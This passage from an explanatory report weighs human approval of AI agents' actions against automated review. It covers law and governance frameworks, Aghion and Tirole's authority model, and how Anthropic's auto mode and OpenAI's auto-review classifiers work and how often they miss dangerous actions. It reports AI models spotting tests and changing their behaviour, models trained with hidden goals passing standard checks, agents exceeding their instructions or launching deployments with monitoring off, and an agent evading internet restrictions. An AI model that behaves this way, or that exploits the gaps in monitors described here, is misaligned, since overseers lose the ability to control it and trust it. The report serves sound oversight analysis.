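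The framework is not law, though. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide. Some of the framework's case studies also don't require approval for each action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs approval before it runs a command on a computer, but that approval can be permanent for a project or command. The user has then approved a type of action, and software decides whether a later command looks suspicious enough to need fresh approval.

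The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists AI agents among the systems the guidelines cover. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports four key expectations. One is that institutions apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to risk. None of the four is a general rule that a person must approve an agent's actions in advance. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents.

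Under the guidelines, institutions need their governance in place by October 2027, including an inventory of their AI systems. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that this inventory should identify the people accountable, and that institutions must maintain strict human control over their AI systems from October 2028. Institutions remain accountable for AI that another company built or runs.

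In July, MAS and a group of financial firms had already published a more specific proposal for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), the framework covers how agents' actions are authorised, when human oversight starts and what institutions record about consequential decisions. Fintech News Singapore calls SAFR "a potential approach", so it is a proposal that institutions may adopt.

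| Text | Approval before the action | Ability to intervene | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Required for high-risk systems | Overseers must be able to reverse results, but needn't review each one |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | No separate rule | Overseers need the authority and support to act | No separate rule |
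| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful human involvement, unless an exception applies | Part of that involvement | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| IMDA's framework | Recommended for high-stakes and irreversible actions | Recommended | Recommended audits of approvals |
| MAS guidelines | No general rule among the key expectations | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Regular review of the controls |
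| SAFR | Proposes when human oversight should start | Part of the proposal | Records of consequential decisions |

None of these texts legally requires a person to approve every high-impact action, so a company that adopts this view would do so voluntarily.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised an objection to relying on a named approver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it, because the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

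One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with a difficult problem at a bad moment. People can face a similar situation when an agent escalates only its hardest cases to them.

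The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description too. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety management and weak supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene.

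The treasurer could end up in the same position if she approves the 480,000-euro payment and the account belongs to a thief. Her digital signature would not show that she had 30 other requests waiting or that the agent had taken the supplier's phone number from an altered record. Better records of approvals can therefore make it easier to blame the wrong person. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* expects that if a high-risk system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter.

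Monitoring the approvers has a similar drawback. IMDA suggests tracking how often each person rejects or changes an agent's actions, and looking for people whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. This could reveal someone who approves everything, but if most of her colleagues do so, the treasurer who checks carefully will look unusual.

### What the organisation owes the approver

Supporters reply that the organisation must give the approver enough time, training and power to refuse, and must remain liable itself. The AI Act already requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, and MAS holds financial institutions accountable for the AI they use. IMDA holds both the organisation and the people who oversee its agents accountable, which leaves open how to divide responsibility between them.

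Time is the easiest of these to test. Suppose the treasurer receives 40 requests a day and needs 15 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take ten hours, before any of her other work. If only three of them involve changed bank details, and the company sends her only those, she needs 45 minutes. A company that keeps sending her all 40 has made her responsible for checks she doesn't have time to do, and should either hire more people or escalate fewer requests.

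Organisations can also train approvers. For this payment, the most useful lesson is to phone the supplier on a number from the original contract, never on one from the new invoice or the agent's request. IMDA adds that overseers should learn about common agent failures, such as relying on outdated policies.

The power to refuse is harder to guarantee. If the company owes 10 per cent annual interest on late payments, holding back 480,000 euros for a week costs about 920 euros, which is cheap if there is a real suspicion of fraud. But the purchasing manager may still complain, and if the supplier turns out to be genuine, the treasurer will seem to have caused trouble for nothing. She has real power to refuse only if her managers accept that some reasonable refusals will prove unnecessary.

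A company will usually remain liable to outsiders without any special arrangement. If it pays a thief, it generally still owes the supplier and may have to pay twice. But its managers can try to pass the loss on to an employee. In 2015 fraudsters posing as the managing director of a Scottish publisher, Peebles Media Group, persuaded its credit controller to send them more than £190,000. The bank refunded part of the money, and the company dismissed her and sued her for the remaining £108,000 or so. Scotland's Court of Session rejected the claim in 2019, but by then she had spent years facing a debt she could hardly have paid.

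The reply therefore depends on the company agreeing in writing, in advance, to bear the loss if the treasurer follows the agreed checks and a payment still goes wrong. German labour law already gives employees some of this protection. They usually owe their employer nothing for slight negligence and only a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, but may have to pay in full for gross negligence.

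It also has to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the accounting firm PwC's Singapore office does this for agents that draft internal reports. A business owner is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a technical team for design and monitoring, and the people who use the drafts for reviewing them. A similar division for the payments agent might look like this.

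| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the supplier's bank details without a check | The manager responsible for supplier records |
| The approval request left out the fact that the details were new | The team that designed the request |
| The treasurer had 40 requests and two hours | The managers who set her workload |
| She had the time and the right number but didn't phone | The treasurer |
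| She phoned, but the thief had also taken over the supplier's phone line | Nobody individually, and the company bears the loss |

With these arrangements, the reply holds in the treasurer's case. She is responsible for a check she could have made, and other people are responsible for the failures they could have prevented. This doesn't show that she would reject enough fraudulent payments to make the review worthwhile, which depends on how often real reviewers catch bad proposals.

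The reply fails when no amount of support would give the approver a real choice. For example, if an engineer has 60 seconds to decide whether an agent may disconnect an infected server, training won't give her time to find out what else depends on that server, and asking for her approval would mainly provide someone to blame. If the company can't wait longer, its managers should decide in advance when the agent may disconnect a server, and take responsibility for that rule themselves.

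## The view that approval after a proposal is often only ratification

An approver with enough time and training may still have little influence if the agent has already made most of the choices before she sees the request. Critics of prior approval think this is common. They call it ratification, which means approving a proposal without forming one's own judgment, and argue that a right to refuse often comes too late to change much.

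### How a proposal can settle the outcome

Suppose the invented company wants to spend less on packaging and gives the job to an AI purchasing agent. About 60 firms could supply it. The agent compares them and sends the purchasing manager three offers, recommending a three-year contract with the cheapest. She may choose any of the three, or none.

By then the agent has ruled out 57 firms, and she doesn't know why. It has also treated the task as a choice of supplier, although the company might save more by using smaller boxes. The comparison covers prices and delivery times but leaves out that the cheapest firm lost two large customers last year. She could read every line and still sign a contract that she would have rejected if she had started with all 60 firms. This can happen even if the agent doesn't deceive her, because any summary leaves things out.

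Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in research teams, where an AI system that controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision it has no right to make. They consider human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. They add that explanations and confidence scores alone are not enough, because they have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

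A right to refuse gives a person more control when refusing is safe. If the treasurer refuses the 480,000-euro payment, the money stays in the account, and she doesn't have to think of a better payment. The purchasing manager needs packaging, so refusing all three offers helps her only if she can find a fourth. The argument that approval is often only ratification is therefore stronger for choices among many options than for yes-or-no decisions.

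### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled this argument mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often approve whatever projects the company's divisions propose.

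The model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and makes recommendations. Aghion and Tirole had human employees in mind, but the purchasing agent can take the same role. The two can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects all look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one at random. Three numbers describe the situation:

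- *E* is the probability that the principal learns what each project would yield.
- *e* is the probability that the agent learns this.
- *α* measures how far their interests agree, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. If the principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her, the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average. In the simplest version, *α* is the probability that both have the same favourite.

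With probability *E*, the principal is informed and picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. With probability 1 − *E*, she is uninformed. If the agent is informed, it then recommends its own favourite, and she approves because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

The agent has real authority when it is informed and the principal is not. If the principal is informed with probability *E* = 0.2 and the agent with probability *e* = 0.9, the agent's proposal settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases. The principal decides 20 per cent on her own information, and nothing happens in the other 8 per cent. She has formal authority over every case. Approving the proposal is the best she can do when she is uninformed, so it isn't a sign of laziness.

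Approval records would not show this clearly. With *α* at 0.9, she overrules the agent when both are informed and disagree, which happens in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 per cent of cases. With *α* at 1, she would never overrule it, although she would still decide a fifth of cases on her own information.

Aghion and Tirole point out another difficulty with counting refusals. A subordinate may never propose a project he expects his superior to reject, so a right to refuse can influence proposals even when nobody uses it. This is a good reply to the claim that the right changes little, but it is less reassuring if a developer trains an AI agent to get its proposals approved, since the agent might learn to write more persuasive requests instead of making better proposals.

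### As proposals multiply

A treasurer who has two hours a day for approvals and needs 15 minutes to check a case properly can check eight cases a day. If she always learns what she needs to know from a check, *E* is eight divided by the number of decisions per day. The table keeps *e* at 0.9.

| Decisions a day | *E* | Settled by the agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 54% |
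| 40 | 0.2 | 72% |
| 80 | 0.1 | 81% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 88% |

She makes only eight decisions on her own information, however many formally belong to her. When there are 400 decisions a day, the agent's proposals determine about 353 of them.

Aghion and Tirole's principal also chooses how much to investigate, and she continues until the burden of a little more checking equals the value of the extra information to her, (1 − *αe*)*B*. Because her attention is limited, each additional subordinate makes the others harder to check. Aghion and Tirole nevertheless find that the best organisation keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because employees who expect less interference put more effort into finding good projects. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, since a company can make them research every case thoroughly however often someone overrules them.

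The same expression implies that better agents get less scrutiny. If *α* is 0.9 and the agent improves so that *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of checking falls from 0.55*B* to 0.19*B*, and a sensible principal checks less. The agent's real authority then grows both because *e* has risen and because *E* has fallen. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq describes how, in practice, doubting any one result seems irrational when a system is right 99.7 per cent of the time, and colleagues see the person who won't approve before she understands as the cause of delay.

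Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal investigates only after the proposal arrives, and the project loses value while she does. The less time there is, the sooner she gives up and approves. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent whose favourite project differs from hers might therefore delay its proposal, and that she could treat lateness as a warning. By that reasoning, a payment request that arrives ten minutes before the bank's deadline deserves extra attention.

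### When ratification does little harm

If *α* is 1, the agent always recommends what the principal would have chosen, so she loses nothing by ratifying. Otherwise her expected loss from ratifying is (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *α*)*B*. With *E* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.9, she loses 0.7 per cent of *B* if *α* is 0.99, and 36 per cent if *α* is 0.5. But a treasurer who checks eight of 40 cases avoids eight hours of checking a day, which is probably worth the expected loss for routine invoices from familiar suppliers.

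The basic model also assumes that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. The 480,000-euro payment doesn't fit this assumption, since a thief may get all of it, while a week's delay costs only about 920 euros in interest. If a check would take a week and the treasurer knows nothing else, she should approve only when fewer than about one in 520 such payments is fraudulent. She should probably refuse a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday.

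Aghion and Tirole allow for harmful projects in a variation on the model. If the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify, the principal can withhold approval until the evidence rules out the harmful projects. The treasurer could refuse every payment to changed bank details until she receives a confirmation that she can trace to the supplier's old phone number. Her right to refuse would then have real force even though she hadn't investigated the case herself. The agent's statement that the details are genuine wouldn't be enough.

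But an agent may have a reason to withhold such evidence. In the model, a subordinate shares information that would help his superior investigate only if *β* is greater than *e*, where *β* is the share of his maximum benefit that he would get from her favourite project. If *e* is 0.9, he gains by helping her only if their interests agree very closely.

### Whether an AI agent's interests agree with its user's

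Aghion and Tirole take the degree of agreement as given, but for AI agents it is disputed. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't guarantee that their agents pursue the intended goals. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem. The report cites recent work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue goals other than the intended ones.

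Anthropic has told potential investors much the same. In its share prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company acknowledges that models' awareness of testing significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models may act against a user's original intent, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. Because a prospectus lists whatever could go wrong, these warnings show that Anthropic considers the problem real, but not how often it occurs.

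An agent can also have the wrong goal for ordinary reasons. In one of Mondaq's hypothetical examples, a cost-cutting agent postpones necessary maintenance because its reward depends only on cost. Similarly, a payments agent judged by how many invoices it pays on time would tend to favour releasing the 480,000 euros.

None of this proves that *α* is low for a typical payments agent. A company can estimate it for routine work by checking a random sample of cases outside the normal approval queue, which Mondaq's article recommends for other reasons. But the result may not apply to unusual decisions. An agent could handle thousands of invoices exactly as the treasurer would and still disagree with her about a change to its own monitoring. Every copy of that agent would probably disagree in the same way, whereas a thousand employees would be unlikely to all have the same fault.

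### Setting the options first, or hearing a rival case

One remedy is for people to set the options before the agent makes a proposal. The purchasing manager could write down what the company needs and which kinds of solution the agent must compare, including smaller boxes. The agent could add options but would have to mark them as its own. Aghion and Tirole give some support for starting early. They observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only after receiving the documents usually have to accept them.

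Starting early takes more of the manager's time, because she can't build on the agent's report. The extra time is reasonable for a three-year contract but not for 40 payments a day. For frequent decisions, she can set the options once by making a rule, such as allowing payments to changed bank details only after a call to the old number. Such rules can also bring the agent's proposals closer to the company's interests by excluding the worst ones.

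The company could also ask a colleague or another AI system to prepare a rival case, perhaps for a different supplier or for refusing the payment. Suppose *E* is 0.2, and the rival finds and proves the decisive facts in half the cases where the principal would otherwise be uninformed. Then *E* rises to 0.6, and the first agent's real authority falls from 72 to 36 per cent. Like a second signatory, however, the rival would need its own sources.

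A rival checks a proposal best if it gains something by finding faults. In Aghion and Tirole's discussion, superiors with conflicting interests have more reason to investigate a project and are more likely to veto it, while partners with the same interests may leave the checking to each other. But a subordinate may be able to play superiors off against each other when they decide collectively. This is theory about human organisations, and Aghion and Tirole do not measure how well either remedy works.

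### Reserved decisions

An organisation can also reserve some decisions for people, however capable its agents become. If few decisions are reserved, those people have time to investigate each case, which keeps *E* high where it matters most. But reserving a decision determines only who has formal authority over it.

Pistillo and colleagues apply this idea to AI companies that use their own agents to develop new models. They call the gradual transfer of work, review and decisions to these agents "Handoff". They consider the transfer of decisions the least advanced part. They divide decision-making into direction-setting, which covers what to research and which experiments to run, and authorisation, the final approval of actions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong.

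Anthropic estimates that Claude already "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and choosing the direction was the only meaningful role left for a person. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if agents also come to choose the direction, people may lose track of which goals the research serves. A chief executive could then have the final say on a training run even though agents had chosen the research behind it.

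They suggest that a list of consequential decisions could include:

- approving an expensive training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which saved version of a model to develop further
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

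The case for human control is especially strong for decisions to weaken oversight, because an agent that wrongly weakened it could make its own later mistakes harder to find. Pistillo and colleagues note that a classification of AI research tasks by the research institute Epoch AI includes decisions about what to add to the main model but none about relaxing the monitoring of agents.

### Who decides at AI companies now

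According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most consequential decisions are still made by senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers and safety committees. For this they cite documents from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks other developers already create.

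Anthropic's Trust may be a weaker check than it looks. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share registration as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. At OpenAI, the board's safety and security committee has had the power since September 2024 to delay a model's release until the company addresses safety concerns.

These arrangements show who decides today, but they don't commit Anthropic to always having people decide. The main sections of Anthropic's policy don't list any decisions that AI agents may never make. The chief executive could apparently follow the policy while approving a recommendation that agents wrote from evidence that agents collected. Anthropic partly anticipates this, noting that AI systems might one day produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends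 very high standards of evidence in that case, but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it unconditionally.

Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions any leading AI company commits to reserving for people. In an amendment to its share registration, filed on 2 November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions", which it didn't specify, as agents do more of its research.

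A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that it won't promise to take alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a significant lead over its competitors. The board can change the policy again after consulting the Trust, so it could also remove any list of reserved decisions added to the policy.

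### What Apollo wants companies to disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people and any cases where an agent made one anyway. They also want to know how companies make sure that the people responsible form their own judgment, because they expect ratification to be common. They cite Aghion and Tirole's model and a recent experiment in which people usually chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Companies could report how often people reject proposals with planted flaws, as evidence of independent judgment.

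Pistillo and colleagues propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, set up a task force to write a common standard. Companies would report the information to the government, publish it in their safety reports, or both, and independent assessors would check it. Apollo already tests automated monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might gain work from such a standard. But Apollo's doubts about voluntary reporting have some basis. Pistillo and colleagues report that the most extensive independent assessment so far, of Anthropic, was published without most of the decisive evidence. The assessment also omitted a planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety.

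Reports of agents crossing a limit would be useful because similar incidents have already happened. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If OpenAI had publicly reserved decisions to weaken oversight for people, outsiders could tell whether those deployments broke its own rules.

A list of reserved decisions could still hide that the people making them are overloaded, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. A company might reserve 50 decisions a month for one executive who has ten hours to make them, which leaves 12 minutes for each training run or deployment. Companies should also disclose how many reserved decisions each person makes, how long that person spends on them, and whether they saw any alternatives before the agent recommended one.

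## The view that automated reviewers should settle most cases

People's attention is limited, and a company can add AI agents much faster than it can hire people to check them. Supporters of automated review conclude that people should set the limits on what agents may do, and automated reviewers should decide whether to allow actions that come near those limits. People would decide only the few cases that remain.

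### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose the invented company runs 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour. If it escalates 10 per cent of those 1,000 actions, people receive 100 requests an hour. At three minutes each, checking them would occupy five reviewers full-time. The treasurer needs 15 minutes to check a payment properly, and at that rate the company would need 25 reviewers.

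Even at three minutes a request, five reviewers wouldn't be enough. Requests arrive unevenly, so the reviewers are sometimes idle and sometimes behind, and they have no spare time to clear a backlog once it forms. A sixth reviewer raises the team's capacity to 120 requests an hour. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and checking times vary randomly around three minutes (an exponential distribution). The average wait in hours before someone starts on a request is then

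*C* / (120 − λ)

where *C* is the probability that all six reviewers are busy when it arrives.

| Requests an hour (λ) | Share of reviewers' time in use | *C* | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 0.10 | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 0.59 | 1.8 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 0.78 | 4.7 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 0.89 | 11 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 0.98 | 59 minutes |

If the company adds ten agents, requests reach 120 an hour and the queue grows without limit. Sato's fatigue rule could cause the same problem at 100 requests an hour, because making one of the six reviewers rest for 30 minutes leaves five with no spare capacity.

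AI companies already run far more than 50 agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. At the invented company's rates, those agents would keep 3,000 reviewers busy around the clock. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) expect the volume of AI-written code at OpenAI to exceed what people can thoroughly oversee. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

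### What people do with frequent prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and warns that people who click "approve" so often stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

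A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. Some of those users may only have wanted a small change, but people seem to engage more with one large decision than with dozens of small ones.

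Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Without an automated reviewer, these users would realistically have hardly any review.

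Anthropic also compared its automated reviewer with 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

### Anthropic's auto mode

That reviewer is part of auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026 and made the default in August for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Fixed rules first let through actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one before it happens.

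The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't influence the result. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. Later versions also receive a few facts about the agent's environment, such as whether an upload's destination is public.

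The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic has set it to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model considers the case again and reasons in writing before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second stage reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

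The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including mass deletion, switching off logs and releasing software to the public without review. Organisations can change these rules, add exceptions and list the systems they trust. They can also forbid some actions even if a user asks for them.

After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops relying on it and asks a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead.

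In the March tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewer could make the same mistake by taking an instruction to pay this month's invoices as permission to send 480,000 euros to a new account.

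The invented company's agents produce 800 requests in an eight-hour day. If one in 1,000 were dangerous and the reviewer missed 17 per cent of those, a dangerous action would go through about every seven working days. A company could accept that if the action were deleting a backed-up file, but not if it were paying a thief.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. It intends auto mode for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, or whose tasks don't justify the time approvals take. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, because it may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear.

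### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit permitted folders and run local commands. Anything beyond that, including most network access, needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that OpenAI released in April to answer these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

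According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. If it denies a request, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer method or stop and ask the user. The software stops the run after repeated denials.

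Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody had to approve them.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of those denials Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. If the invented company's 100 requests an hour followed the same pattern, a person would receive one about every two and a half hours and could spend an hour on it. This reduction is the most practical argument for automated review, although OpenAI warns that the proportions depend on the work and the settings. The automated reviewer approved 99 per cent of the requests it received, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether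 it was more careful than they were.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety mostly on artificial cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

| System | Test | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
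| Auto-review | Artificial attacks through instructions hidden in content | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | A harder set of whole runs, where denying any action counts as a catch | 3.9% |

The tests are too different to show which system is better. The 0.7 per cent figure also covers only attacks that run an attacker's code or send out secrets or files. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8 per cent, although the company considers most of the additional misses minor.

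### Reviewing transcripts after the fact

Auto mode and auto-review decide on an action before it happens. AI companies also run monitors that examine records of what their agents have already done. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. They report that monitors flag roughly 100,000 of these and that people read about 50 of the flagged ones, which is at most about one in a million of the total.

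This review happens after the fact, so it can't replace approval beforehand. Anthropic almost always reviews transcripts within a week, which is soon enough to find a recurring fault in an agent but too late to stop a payment.

Even when a person starts reviewing an alert quickly, an agent can have hours to act. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Flagging and starting the review faster could have saved at most 18 minutes. Letting software suspend the run while the person investigated could have saved much more.

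Without effective monitoring, detecting an incident can take months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that by the company's own account, one incident in its evaluations in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

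A serious incident could also produce more flags than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags arriving at once. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them. A company would surely move more staff to the task, but those staff would need to understand the agents' work well enough to judge it.

### Shared blind spots

An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, especially if one developer built both. In auto mode, one Claude model reviews another's actions. If both had learned to accept a letter on a supplier's headed paper as proof of new bank details, the reviewer would approve a fraudulent payment for the same reason the agent proposed it. A second automated reviewer would add little protection if it made the same mistakes.

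Anthropic partly addresses this by hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and command results, the classifier did worse on the test of agents exceeding their instructions. Hiding this material prevents the agent from passing on its reasoning, but it can't remove assumptions that both models acquired in training. It also removes useful evidence. Anthropic concedes that if a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up its number or invented it. Such a reviewer would have the same difficulty with the supplier's new account number. It could refuse the payment because the user never mentioned that account, but someone would still have to phone to find out whether the supplier had really changed banks.

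OpenAI relies on separating the reviewer from the main agent. The main agent has to finish the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, so it has less reason to approve a bad one. However, Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that it isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer checks nothing. OpenAI therefore recommends additional monitoring, for example of the agent's written reasoning. Outside testers have examined auto mode and auto-review, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode against the attacks they found.

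A treasurer who misunderstands a rule puts one company's money at risk, while an attack that exploits a flaw in a widely used automated reviewer could work against thousands of companies. But the reviewer's developer can correct the flaw for all of them with one update, which is faster than retraining thousands of treasurers.

The developers also reply that automated reviewers should be compared with what people actually do. Anthropic examined user sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode, though less strongly than the experiment does, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each. Another AI model graded the harm, and it could have had blind spots.

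### Deciding what reaches people

If software settles most cases, it also determines which ones reach a person. In auto mode, the number of blocked actions triggers the switch to a person, regardless of the potential harm. Repeated attempts at something trivial could therefore interrupt the user, while a single irreversible command that the classifier wrongly labels as authorised runs without a prompt.

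The same problem affects review after the fact. At Anthropic, automated filters and AI-written summaries help select the 50 transcripts that people read out of 100,000 flagged ones. If a filter wrongly dismisses a serious case, no person reads it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic hasn't extensively tested the summarising or the human review.

Supporters can answer that people still make the important choice when they write the rules. But a rule only covers risks that someone has thought of, and users who never change the settings depend on the developer's judgment. Whoever adds an exception in effect decides every later action it covers. A company should therefore include changes to the reviewer's rules among its reserved decisions.

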